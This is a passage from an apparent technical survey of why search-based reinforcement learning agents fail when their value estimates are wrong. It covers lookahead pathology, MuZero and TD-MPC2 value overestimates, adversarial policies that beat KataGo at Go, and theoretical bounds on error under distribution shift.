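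| Breakout | 385 | 620 | 377 | 327 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,644 | 4,021 | 2,398 | 3,600 |
| Space Invaders | 675 | 2,550 | 1,132 | 2,162 |
| Video Pinball | 229,129 | 345,742 | 163,720 | 641,235 |

At depth 4 the agents beat Rainbow in four of the five games, even though search was so slow that they could train on only about 1 million frames, compared with 30 million without search. The comparison shows what search can add, but it doesn't show which learning method is better, because the agents also had a simulator, which DQN and Rainbow do not use.

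Using search during training may not prevent value errors if the value function learns about a different policy. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem in MR.Q, an agent that performed worse with search added. The search chooses the actions that go into the training data, but the value targets are based on the actions that the agent's separate policy network would take next. The value function must then estimate the value of actions that the data does not contain, and the paper hypothesizes that this causes overestimates. Using search to compute the targets would remove the mismatch, but the paper says this would take too much computation.

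Hallak and colleagues were able to use such targets, and the effect varied by game. At depth 4, using the value computed in the tree raised the Space Invaders score from 1,452 to 2,550 but lowered the Asteroids score from 17,929 to 15,434.

### Lookahead pathology in games

By 1980, researchers had noticed that deeper search could lead to worse moves in games. The usual method for two-player games was minimax, which backs up the maximum value at the player's turns and the minimum at the opponent's. In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) described an infinite class of games in which searching deeper with minimax makes the decision more and more random. Beal reported a similar result the same year, and the effect became known as lookahead pathology.

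The cause is related to maximization bias, but here maxima push errors up and minima push them down, so the estimates can become less reliable without becoming too high overall. In a game where every position has two moves and is a win or a loss for the player to move, a position is lost only if both moves lead to wins for the opponent. If the leaves are independent of one another and 61.8% of them are wins for the player to move, the same proportion holds at every level above them.

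Suppose an evaluation function gets 1% of leaves wrong. The program misjudges a lost position if it misjudges either of the two positions after it, which doubles the error rate. It can misjudge a won position only by misjudging the positions after it that are lost for the opponent, so errors there are somewhat rarer. Overall, small error rates grow by a factor of about 1.24 per level. After ten levels the error rate at the root is about 7.5%, so the program would have been more accurate if it had evaluated the position directly.

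*A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (2013) attributes the problem to applying minimax to estimated leaf values. Minimax is optimal for the true values, but a program that stops searching early has only estimates, and applying minimax to them does not necessarily give a good estimate of the true minimax value.

Yet chess programs play better when they search deeper. The model differs from chess in several ways, especially in the independence of its leaves. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, review this research and report that pathology is worst in games with many moves per position, little similarity between the values of neighboring positions, and an evaluation function with only a few distinct values. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) found that representing values and errors as real numbers was enough to remove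 the pathology from its model of minimax. Pathology that is rare across whole games can still occur in particular positions. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, argue that any game both players can win should have some sections where deeper search is worse, and they modified minimax to stop early when it detects such a section.

Nguyen and Ramanujan extended the question to Monte-Carlo tree search by testing UCT on artificial games in which every position is a win or a loss. When a player is winning, at least one move keeps the win, and each other move loses it with a fixed probability, the critical rate. They generated 500 games for each setting and compared UCT's choice of first move after 10 simulations with its choice after up to 100,000. To make the leaf evaluations realistic, they sampled them from the scores that the chess engine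 Stockfish gives to won and lost positions.

At a critical rate of 1, more search eventually made the choices worse for every branching factor, evaluation function and exploration setting tested. At 0.9, the effect was clearest with high branching factors and heavy exploration, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared.

Surprisingly, perfect leaf evaluations do not always help. If UCT explores so heavily that it visits all moves about equally, the value of a first move becomes the average over everything below it, including blunders by both sides. Just after the first move, the winning choice leads to a position that is certainly won and the losing choice to one that is certainly lost. With b moves per position and critical rate q, each further level multiplies the difference in the share of winning positions by

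k = 1 − q(1 − 1/b).

For q = 1 and b = 2, the difference halves at every level and is 0.1% after ten levels. For b = 5, it shrinks fivefold per level. Nguyen and Ramanujan's theorem requires a very large exploration constant, about 8,500 for 1,000 simulations, but in their experiments the pathology often appeared with much smaller constants.

They estimate that 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled have a critical rate above 0.9, so the conditions are not unusual. However, the rate in chess varies between positions, and they leave open whether UCT shows the pathology in real games. Braun's chess player became much stronger with more visits, which is evidence that the pathology doesn't dominate ordinary play.

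### Averaging instead of taking the maximum

UCT fails in these games because its averages include moves that a good player would reject. But averaging has an advantage when the leaf estimates are noisy. In the AlphaZero paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues argue that a neural network may make spurious errors, which tend to cancel when the search averages over a large subtree. Minimax carries the largest errors up to the root. AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, but the programs also had different evaluation functions, so the match does not isolate the effect of averaging.

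Averaging reduces only the errors that the leaves do not share. Suppose the search averages 100 leaves below each of the 17 unfamiliar actions. If every leaf has an independent error of 0.3, the error of each average is only 0.03. The highest average is then about 0.85, and the agent correctly prefers the familiar action. Now suppose half of the error variance is common to all the leaves below an action. The highest of the 17 averages is then about 1.18, and the agent chooses wrongly because the search still takes a maximum across actions, which favors those with a high shared error. Even a million leaves per action would hardly change the result.

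The averaging also becomes weaker as PUCT concentrates its visits. A node's average increasingly reflects its best-looking continuation, and with enough visits it approaches the maximum. *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2019) makes the trade-off adjustable. Averages tend to underestimate a node's optimal value and maxima tend to overestimate it, so the paper backs up a power mean,

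( Σ wᵢ · xᵢ^p )^(1/p),

where xᵢ is the value of move i and wᵢ is its share of the visits. Setting p = 1 gives the average, and a very large p gives nearly the maximum. If two moves have values of 0.9 and 0.5 and the first has three quarters of the visits, the average is 0.80 and the power mean with p = 4 is 0.84. Choosing p balances the two biases.

AlphaZero's policy prior is a further safeguard. He et al. measured its effect in MuZero by running the search with the trained prior and with a uniform one. With the uniform prior, the search moved further from the agent's usual behavior and the value predictions had larger errors. When they removed the prior's influence entirely and let the search rely on the learned model, it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior in place, more simulations improved play in Breakout, but never beyond the level the agent reached by following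 the prior without search.

*VPFlow* (2026) reports a similar contrast for an agent that learns to reach goals from a fixed dataset. Searching freely over actions with its learned model gave a lower success rate than following its policy directly. Search helped when it varied only the random input to the policy, which was trained to produce actions like those in the data. Both restrictions work much like the penalty in Bellman-corrected tree search. They favor actions familiar to the agent, and they have the same drawback when the best action is one it has rarely tried.

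## How do AlphaZero-style agents fail in unfamiliar states?

A policy prior keeps the search close to the moves an agent would normally play. But in a two-player game the opponent chooses half the moves, and can take the game into positions where both the prior and the value network are wrong. This happened to KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns much as AlphaZero does and plays far better than any human. KataGo has the exact rules of Go, so its search never mispredicts where a move leads. Agents such as MuZero plan with a learned model, which has errors too.

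### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo. That version had trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days, and even without search it played about as well as a top-100 European player. The attacking program, or adversary, can only place stones or pass, like any other player, but it can run KataGo's network on any position.

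Training followed AlphaZero's loop with two changes. The adversary played against a frozen KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own turns. In its tree search, it sampled the opponent's replies from KataGo's policy network, so the search favoured lines that beat KataGo even when a good player would refute them. An untrained network would lose every game to KataGo at full strength, so the adversary started against networks from early in KataGo's training and moved on to stronger ones. The final stages gradually increased how much search KataGo used.

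The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo trained with, a player scores nothing for an area that still contains enemy stones. The adversary left stones scattered in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed without removing them, and the adversary then passed and won on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo.

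KataGo's value network was badly wrong in these games against the adversary. In all 250 sampled games, it gave KataGo more than a 99.5% chance of winning after KataGo's last move, but KataGo won only 3. On average, it predicted a win by 135 points when KataGo was one move from losing by 86. The outcome was not inherently hard to predict, since the adversary's value network, which had trained on such games, predicted a 98.6% win rate for the adversary when the true rate was 98.8%. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo's value network failed because the games were so different from its self-play.

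Once KataGo searched with 32 visits per move, the adversary could no longer beat it. The end of the game is only two passes away, so even a small search can reach it and replace the network's estimate with the real score.

Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained a second adversary. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The second adversary leads KataGo into building a group that closes into a ring around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. The group is usually so large that KataGo cannot recover.

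| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The first two rows include the rule against early passing and the last two do not, but this makes little difference, since the adversary won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits without the rule. Each of the last two rows covers only 50 games, so the drop from 82% to 72% could be chance. Even at 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo lost most of its games.

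The adversary earned only a novice's ranking in over 2,300 games against people on a public Go server. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy by studying its games, then used it to win 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the server, a version of KataGo that someone else ran. The weakness therefore covers a whole class of positions rather than one exact sequence of moves, and human players recognize these positions easily.

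### Value, prior or search depth

KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of a game it was losing, then collapsed, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring. Even after a search of 4,096 visits, KataGo's predictions of the result were much worse than in ordinary self-play until about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

The value network's error also gives the prior more influence over the search. Suppose the network assigns 0.99 to the position after every plausible move, including the moves that lose the ring. All the Q values are then equal, so the visit shares match the prior. A move that saves the ring gets only the share of visits set by its prior until some simulations reach the capture and lower the value of the other moves. How soon that happens depends on how far away the capture is.

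Wang and colleagues tested how much search KataGo needed to avoid losing. They took ten games that it had lost with 1,600 visits per move, had an expert identify the last position in each game from which KataGo could still have won, and ran the search there with more visits.

| Visits | Positions where KataGo ranked a winning move first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
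| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

More search did improve KataGo's judgement here. This is better evidence than the adversary's falling win rates, which could have another cause. The adversary models KataGo as a player without search, so it predicts KataGo's replies less accurately as KataGo searches more.

But these ten games came from an early version of the adversary, which had trained against at most 256 visits. The final version had trained against up to 131,072. In 25 of its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 moves in the earlier version's wins. The adversary had apparently learned to play toward positions where the capture was too many moves away for the search to find. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions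 from games it had lost with a million visits per move. It chose a losing move in all five.

Depth alone may not explain those five failures. A billion visits, spread evenly, could cover every sequence of eight moves with 13 candidates at each step, since 13^8 is about 816 million. If the traps were around eight moves deep, KataGo had enough visits to find them and must have spent most of those visits on lines that the prior favoured and the value network wrongly approved. But the traps in these positions may have been deeper than average, so depth alone could still be the explanation.

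The chess puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected were easier for search because Leela's value network was usually right where its prior was wrong. KataGo's value network was wrong about the same positions as its prior, so it could not correct the prior's mistakes.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

One possible fix is to add the missing positions to the training data. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring of stones. The existing adversary soon rarely won, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. But after further training against the repaired networks, the adversary won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games when it used 100,000.

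Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair on newer networks and also tried two other repairs. They trained an adversary against each repaired program. The table gives the adversary's win rate when the program used 65,536 visits per move.

| Repair | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Ring positions in KataGo's self-play, up to May 2024 | 56% |
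| Nine rounds of training against successive adversaries | 42% |
| A vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network | 78% |

By May 2024, the share of self-play games that started from special positions had grown to a few tenths of a percent. The new adversary succeeded with a larger, more oblong ring. Another adversary found a different weakness in KataGo's December 2023 network. KataGo gives away two stones even though a rule against repeating positions will stop it from recapturing, and the network's input lists the moves this rule forbids. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits but did less well against larger searches.

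For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo. The final network lost only a few percent of its games against adversaries it had trained with. The 42% in the table is the win rate of the last adversary, which the network had not yet trained against. They also trained a separate adversary from an early checkpoint, using less than 5% of the computation used to train the repaired network. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The original KataGo had lost almost every game at 4,096 visits, so the extra training made search more effective, at least against an adversary trained with this little computation.

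The third repair replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer to test an explanation proposed by KataGo's developer. The developer suggested that a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe that fails when the group is large. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one through self-play until it played at roughly the level of top humans with 32,768 visits, but it had the same weakness. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of games even to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. The convolutional design is therefore not the cause, or at least not the only one.

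Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes these failures. A program that plays against a copy of itself meets an opponent with the same blind spots, so training doesn't steer either side toward the positions that would expose them. Training on examples of such positions corrects the values near those examples, but the correction generalizes poorly. Yet to a human, the various rings differ only in unimportant details and are equally easy to defend against. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them.

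### When the model is wrong too

MuZero's search can fail for a further reason, because its model may predict the wrong consequences of a move. He and colleagues studied this with 30 trained agents on Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on Breakout. For a sequence of h actions, they defined the error as

| Σ γ^k · r_k − Σ γ^k · u_k |, with k running from 0 to h − 1,

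where r_k is the reward that the real environment pays at step k and u_k is the reward that the model predicts.

This error was larger for action sequences that the agent was less likely to play, but it also occurred under the agent's own policy. The predictions were almost exact over a few steps, and the error then grew steadily up to the longest horizon tested, which was 10 steps in the first two environments and 5 in Breakout. MuZero had trained its model over these same horizons.

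He and colleagues then tested how far these errors limit planning. They replaced the value network at the leaves with random rollouts inside the model, and ran the same search with an exact model so that any difference between the two was due to the learned model. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, planning with the learned model and the trained prior did better than the prior alone, but the improvement was much smaller than with the exact model.

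When He and colleagues replaced the trained prior with a uniform one, more simulations soon made up for the change if the search used the exact model. The disadvantage persisted with the learned model, as one would expect if the prior also keeps the search where the model is accurate. Breakout did not fit this pattern, and they measured the prior's protective effect directly only in Cart Pole, early in training.

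With its value network, MuZero played substantially better than its prior in all three environments. In Breakout, search that used random rollouts instead of the value network never beat the prior, so the network probably provides much of the benefit of search in that game. However, random rollouts are a crude substitute, so the comparison may exaggerate the network's contribution.

### Exact models with unreliable values

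Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues ran the opposite experiment in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. They kept MuZero's value network and replaced the learned model with an exact simulator. Their eight tasks included Atari games, 9×9 Go, simulated robots and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

In one test, Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search of trained agents with breadth-first search, which expands every action at one depth before going deeper and ignores the policy prior. Scores collapsed with any amount of search, whether the model was learned or exact. With the exact simulator, the value function was the only learned component the search used, so it must have caused the collapse. In Sokoban, which has five actions, breadth-first search with five expansions tries each action once and picks the one whose next state has the highest value. This worked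 much worse than following the policy prior without search. Hamrick and colleagues attribute the collapse to larger value errors after actions the policy rarely takes. Hallak and colleagues found that plain search made trained Atari agents worse for the same reason, though their agents had no MuZero-style prior.

Hamrick and colleagues also trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pac-Man, and tested how well search worked in new mazes, some of a different type. When agents searched with the learned model, scores rose very slightly up to 125 simulations per move and then fell sharply. Searching with the exact simulator raised scores more, especially for agents trained on few mazes. But these scores levelled off well below those of agents trained directly on the new mazes, and they also began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

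A larger search can lower the score even with an exact model, which Hamrick and colleagues consider a milder form of the breadth-first failure. The prior delays the problem, but as visits accumulate, the search still moves further from the prior and into states with poor value estimates.

Search helped more during training than at test time. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100, agents that used one step of lookahead in training and none at test time reached a median of 46.7. Using full search only to compute the policy's training targets raised the median to 68.5, and using it only to choose the actions that produce the training data raised it to 66.7. Doing both raised it to 90.3, still without search at test time. Much of the benefit of search in these tasks came from better training, which also brings the value function's data closer to the states that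 a good policy visits. The main exceptions were Go and Acrobot (swinging up a two-jointed arm), where search at test time helped a great deal.

### Data that never correct the value function

Choosing training actions by search can cause its own kind of mismatch, as the previous section described for MR.Q. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the resulting errors in TD-MPC2, a widely used agent for controlling simulated robots. TD-MPC2 learns a model, a policy network and a value function. To choose an action, its planner samples hundreds of three-step action sequences, some from the policy network, and scores each by its predicted rewards plus the learned value of the final state. It shifts its sampling towards the best sequences over several rounds, then executes the first action and plans again.

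The value function is supposed to predict the policy network's return. Lin and colleagues checked this by running the policy network for 100 episodes per task and comparing the average return with the predicted value.

| Task | Numbers in each action | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, sliding | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

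In the last task, the predicted value was more than 20 times the actual return. The errors were much larger in the tasks with more complex bodies, but four tasks are too few to separate the effect of the number of action dimensions from that of the tasks' other differences.

Lin and colleagues trace the errors to a mismatch between the actions the policy network chooses and the actions the planner takes. The value targets depend on the policy network's next action. If the planner never takes that action, an overestimate of its value can persist.

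Lookahead can prevent an agent from correcting errors in its value function. Suppose the agent can reach two end states, and the value function overestimates the worse one. From one starting state, the planner finds a reward of 10 on the way to the better end state, so the agent correctly goes there. It never visits the other end state, so it never discovers the overestimate. From a different starting state, where the visible rewards are less decisive, the same overestimate leads it to the worse end state. A greedy agent without lookahead would have gone to the overestimated state at once and learned that it was worse than predicted.

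Still, TD-MPC2 performs well on some tasks despite large overestimates. Lin and colleagues point out that with H steps of lookahead, the planner depends less on the value function than a greedy policy does, by a factor of at least γ^(H−1). But for three steps and γ = 0.99, that factor is 0.98, so the reduced dependence explains very little. A simpler reason may be that a planner only compares action sequences. If the value function overestimates all the final states by the same amount, the ranking of the sequences doesn't change.

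Their remedy leaves the planner alone and moves the policy network closer to it. The policy network normally learns to choose actions with a high Q, with some reward for randomness. Lin and colleagues add a third term, so that it maximizes the average of

Q(s, a) − α · log π(a | s) + β · log μ(a | s),

where π is the policy network and μ is the distribution from which the planner drew its action when it collected the data. The last term is low for actions that the planner was unlikely to take. The value function is then trained on actions that the data cover. The overestimates shrank considerably in all four tasks, and the average score on 14 humanoid tasks more than doubled. On seven other tasks, the average improved only slightly, mainly because of gains with the dog.

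In an ablation on two tasks, a policy network that only imitated the planner performed nearly as well as one that also maximized Q. This suggests that most of the gain, at least on these tasks, came from staying close to the data. Restricting the policy network in this way limits the agent less than restricting the search would, because the planner can still search freely and find better actions than the policy network would choose.

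Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, instead change how the planner scores its candidates. They use several value functions, trained side by side, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. At each step of a candidate plan, the planner subtracts

0.01 × (average of the values) × (standard deviation of the values).

Suppose one final state has an average value of 110 and a standard deviation of 20, and another has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 5. Penalties of 22 and 5 reduce their scores to 88 and 95, so the planner ranks the second state higher.

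The planner also considers far fewer plans. It takes five candidates from the policy network and improves each with one gradient step, which requires 15 evaluations of the model per decision instead of TD-MPC2's 9,216. Comparing fewer plans may reduce maximization bias, since the highest of five normally distributed errors lies on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 512 lies about 3 above it. But a gradient step can also move a plan towards states whose values are overestimated.

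Spieler and Behnke tested the method on 24 control tasks and report that it can substantially improve on the underlying policy and, with a strong policy, outperform TD-MPC2. Those results come from the whole method, not the penalty alone. Value functions trained on the same data and policy targets can share an error, in which case their estimates agree and the penalty is small. The penalty can also only lower a score, so if the estimated value of a good but unfamiliar state is already too low, the planner becomes even less likely to choose it.

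### Short games

Errors in leaf values do less damage when the search covers a large part of the remaining game. *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) describes an agent for the official doubles format of competitive Pokémon, in which games last only 5 to 20 turns, both players choose their moves at the same time, and some information is hidden. Its engine calculates the possible outcomes of each pair of moves almost exactly. The search grows a tree, partly with PUCT, and uses a value network at the leaves.

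According to Yu, the main remaining fault is that the value network is too optimistic early in the game, and deeper search masks this without fixing it. The short length of the games may partly explain why deeper search has this effect. In a 10-turn game, searching two turns further covers a fifth of the game and brings the leaves much closer to the end, where the result is easier to judge, whereas two more moves in a 200-move game of Go cover 1%.

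The training targets may help to explain why the network itself stays optimistic. The opponent brings four of its six Pokémon, and the agent does not see which ones, so the network predicts a separate value for each possible selection. For the selection that the opponent really brought, the target can mix the search's estimate V with the final result z:

(1 − λ) · V + λ · z.

For every other selection, the target is V alone. If overestimated leaf values make V too high, the final result never corrects those predictions. Yu also trains the network on positions that self-play rarely reaches, which should reduce this problem.

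The agent needed search to play well. Its policy network alone lost even to a shallow search that simply counted the remaining material. With search, the agent won 59% of 150 best-of-three matches against people on a public server and reached the format's top 500 at its peak. But those opponents were playing to win ordinary games, and KataGo also beat people consistently before anyone trained an opponent to look for its errors.

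## Why do value errors grow with the horizon?

An inaccurate value function can cause only a few bad decisions in a 10-turn game, but it can cause more over a longer horizon. An early mistake can also take the agent to states where its values are even less accurate. How fast the loss grows depends on the assumptions about the errors. In the mildest case, the value function is nearly right in every state, and the loss grows only in proportion to the horizon.

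### When the error is small everywhere

Suppose that an estimate V̂ is within ε of V⋆ at every state, and that an agent always takes the action with the highest r(s, a) + γE[V̂(s′)]. The estimate can make the optimal action look worse than it is by at most γε, and can make another action look better than it is by at most γε. So the agent never chooses an action that is worse than the optimal one by more than 2γε. It may make a mistake of this size at every step, and the discounted sum of the losses is

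2γε · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γε/(1−γ).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss from each decision is at most 0.0198 and the total loss is at most 1.98, or 198 times the error in V̂.

Losses this large are possible. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and an agent in state A can either stay there, with a reward of −0.0198, or move to state B, with a reward of 0. Once in B, it remains there forever with a reward of 0 at each step, so both states have a true value of 0. But V̂ gives A a value of 0.01 and B a value of −0.01. Staying then appears to be worth −0.0198 + 0.99 × 0.01 = −0.0099, and moving appears to be worth 0.99 × (−0.01) = −0.0099. If the agent always breaks the tie by staying, it never leaves A, and its total discounted loss is 1.98.

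*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proves a fixed-horizon counterpart of a bound that Singh and Yee published in 1994. It shows that an agent that acts greedily on estimates of Q⋆ loses at most twice the sum of the largest errors at each of the H steps. If the largest error is 0.01 at each of 100 steps, the loss is at most 2.

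Lookahead improves the bound. A planner that searches h steps with an exact model and uses V̂ only at the leaves misjudges each first action by at most γ^h · ε. If it searches again before every action, the same sum gives a loss of at most

2γ^h · ε/(1−γ).

| Lookahead h | Largest possible loss (ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 1.81 |
| 50 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 0.73 |

The actual improvement can be much larger. In the fee example, a planner that looks two steps ahead counts two fees for staying both steps, so it moves to B at once and loses nothing.

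Hallak and colleagues found that a single step of exact lookahead could ruin a trained Atari agent's performance, even though this bound never gets worse as the search gets deeper. The two results are compatible because ε is the largest error at any state, not the average. If V̂ is wrong by 5 at one state, the bound for one step of lookahead is 990, although rewards between 0 and 1 cannot add up to more than 100 at this discount factor. KataGo's network estimated more than a 99% chance of winning in games it was about to lose, so its ε was close to the largest error possible.

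The proof uses the value error only at leaves that the search can reach from states the agent visits, not at every state. But these leaves usually change with depth, and a deeper search may reach ones with larger errors. At γ = 0.99, one more step of lookahead reduces the factor γ^h by 1%, so the bound gets worse if the largest leaf error rises by slightly more than 1%. The error can easily rise by more than that if the agent's values are accurate only near the states it usually visits.

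### How one action changes which errors matter

A bound based on average errors would be more useful, but then one must know which states to average over. The performance difference lemma gives the answer. For any policy π,

V⋆(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E[ Σ γ^t · ( V⋆(s_t) − Q⋆(s_t, a_t) ) ],

where π generates the states and actions. Each term is the cost of one action, assuming optimal play afterwards. To prove the lemma, write the expected reward at step t as Q⋆(s_t, a_t) minus the expected value of γV⋆(s_{t+1}), and add up these rewards along the trajectory. The lemma also holds if the values of any other policy replace V⋆ and Q⋆.

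The average is over the states that π itself visits, so an early action can determine which later errors count. Suppose an agent has 100 steps without discounting, and its first action takes it to either a familiar or an unfamiliar region. On each later step, errors in its values reduce its return by 0.001 in the familiar region and 0.1 in the unfamiliar one. Entering the unfamiliar region would reduce its return by only 0.05 if it acted optimally afterwards. With its value errors, the total loss is 0.05 + 99 × 0.1 = 9.95, compared with about 0.1 in the familiar region. An evaluation of the first action alone would count only the 0.05.

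Rare blunders can make the loss grow with the square of the horizon. Weisz and colleagues use the fixed-horizon version of the lemma for policies that, in every state, have a probability of at most ζ of taking an action that is worse than optimal by δ or more. If each reward is between 0 and 1, the total loss is at most

Hδ + ζ · H(H + 1)/2.

The second term is quadratic because a mistake with k steps left can lose up to k units of reward, and a longer horizon means both more chances to make a mistake and more reward to lose. With ζ = 0.001 and δ close to 0, the bound is about 5 out of a possible 100 for 100 steps, and about 500 out of a possible 1,000 for 1,000 steps. This is a worst case, since some of the remaining reward can still be earned after most mistakes.

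### From average error on the data to error under a new policy

When an agent acts greedily on an estimate Q̂, the loss at each state is at most the error of Q̂ for the optimal action plus its error for the chosen action. The lemma therefore bounds the total loss by these errors, averaged over the states that the new policy visits. But training keeps the error small only on average over the data.

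Let μ be the distribution of states and actions in the data and d^π their distribution under the new policy. For these two distributions, the earlier bound on errors under distribution shift is

average squared error under d^π ≤ C × average squared error under μ, with C = max of d^π(s, a)/μ(s, a).

Suppose a group of states makes up 0.001 of the data but half of the new policy's visits. If the states within the group appear in the same proportions in both, C is 0.5/0.001 = 500. Suppose also that the error is 2 in these states and 0.01 everywhere else.

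| | Data | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits to the rare states | 0.1% | 50% |
| Average error | 0.012 | 1.005 |
| Root-mean-square error | 0.064 | 1.41 |

The typical error is therefore about 22 times as large under the new policy as on the training data. The bound is √500 × 0.064 = 1.43, which is close to the actual error here.

Over H steps without discounting, the lemma and the density ratio together limit the total loss to

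2H · √C · (root-mean-square error on the data),

provided that C also covers the optimal actions in the states the new policy visits. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 over 100 steps, the error on the data must be below 0.005 if C is 1, but below 0.00022 if C is 500. In ordinary regression the root-mean-square error shrinks at best as one over the square root of the number of samples, so the agent would need about 500 times as much data.

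### Concentrability and coverability

A learner does not know in advance which policy it will end up with, so a guarantee has to consider all the policies it might choose. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, define the concentrability of a data distribution μ as

C_conc(μ) = max over policies π in a class Π, steps h and pairs (s, a) of d_h^π(s, a)/μ_h(s, a).

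The concentrability coefficient, C_conc, bounds how badly a dataset can under-represent the states and actions that some policy might reach. If it is low, fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly fits a function to the Bellman backups of the previous one, can learn a near-optimal policy from a fixed dataset. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in C_conc, the horizon and the logarithm of the number of functions in the class, and does not depend on the number of states. But this result also assumes Bellman completeness, that the Bellman backup of every function in the class is also in the class. Completeness is stronger than realizability, the assumption that the class contains Q⋆. Adding functions to the class can break completeness, because their backups must also be in the class.

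Coverability is the lowest concentrability that any data distribution could achieve:

C_cov = min over μ of C_conc(μ).

It depends on the environment and the class of policies, not on any dataset, and limits how many substantially different places those policies can reach. At a single step, it equals

Σ over (s, a) of [ max over π of d^π(s, a) ].

This is because μ must give every pair at least 1/C_cov times the highest probability with which any policy reaches it, and the probabilities in μ add up to 1. A μ proportional to those highest probabilities achieves the minimum.

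Coverability can be low even when there are many states. Suppose the next screen in a video game is equally likely to be any of a million images, whatever the agent does. Each image adds one millionth to the sum, so the coverability of the states is 1. If the agent could instead choose which image appears, each would add 1 and the coverability would be a million. Xie and colleagues' main example is the block Markov decision process, in which a few hidden states produce many observations. According to Mhammedi and colleagues, its coverability is at most the number of hidden states times the number of actions.

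Deterministic games are much less favorable. If Π contains all policies, every reachable position adds at least 1 to the sum, so coverability in Go is at least the number of positions the player can reach at a given step. A guarantee that depends on this number is useless in practice unless the network greatly restricts the class of policies.

When coverability is low, a learner can explore efficiently without knowing the distribution that achieves it. Xie and colleagues prove this for an existing algorithm, GOLF, which uses a confidence set of value functions. If the total reward per episode is at most 1 and completeness holds, GOLF's total regret over T episodes is at most about H · √(C_cov · T), up to logarithmic factors. The bound on average regret per episode therefore falls as 1/√T.

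A weaker condition requires the data to cover only the optimal policy. This can be enough for learning from a fixed dataset. But such data exist in every environment, since running the optimal policy would produce them, so their existence does not make exploration efficient.

### Why good features are not enough

A planner would need less coverage if its value function extrapolated reliably. The simplest hope is a linear function,

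Q(s, a) = φ₁(s, a)·θ₁ + … + φ_d(s, a)·θ_d,

where the d features φ are known and the d weights θ are not. Since d suitable measurements of Q determine all the weights, one might expect a number of simulator queries polynomial in d and H to be enough, however many states there are. But in the worst case a planner needs exponentially many.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove this for features that are good but not perfect. They assume that the value function of every policy is linear to within an error δ, where δ is at least of order √(H/d). The environment is deterministic, with two actions and a total reward between 0 and 1, and the agent knows all the transitions. Only the rewards are unknown. Finding a policy within 1/2 of optimal with probability 0.9 still takes at least on the order of

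min( number of states, 2^H, exp(dδ²/16) )

trajectories.

In one example, a single leaf of a binary tree pays a reward of 1 and all other states pay nothing. Each state has a feature vector of length 1, and any two are nearly perpendicular, with an inner product between −δ and δ. If the weights equal the feature vector of the rewarded leaf, the linear function gives that leaf a value of 1 and every other leaf a value within δ of 0. The same method works at every level of the tree. Yet a planner that finds no reward at one leaf learns almost nothing about the others, because their feature vectors are nearly perpendicular.

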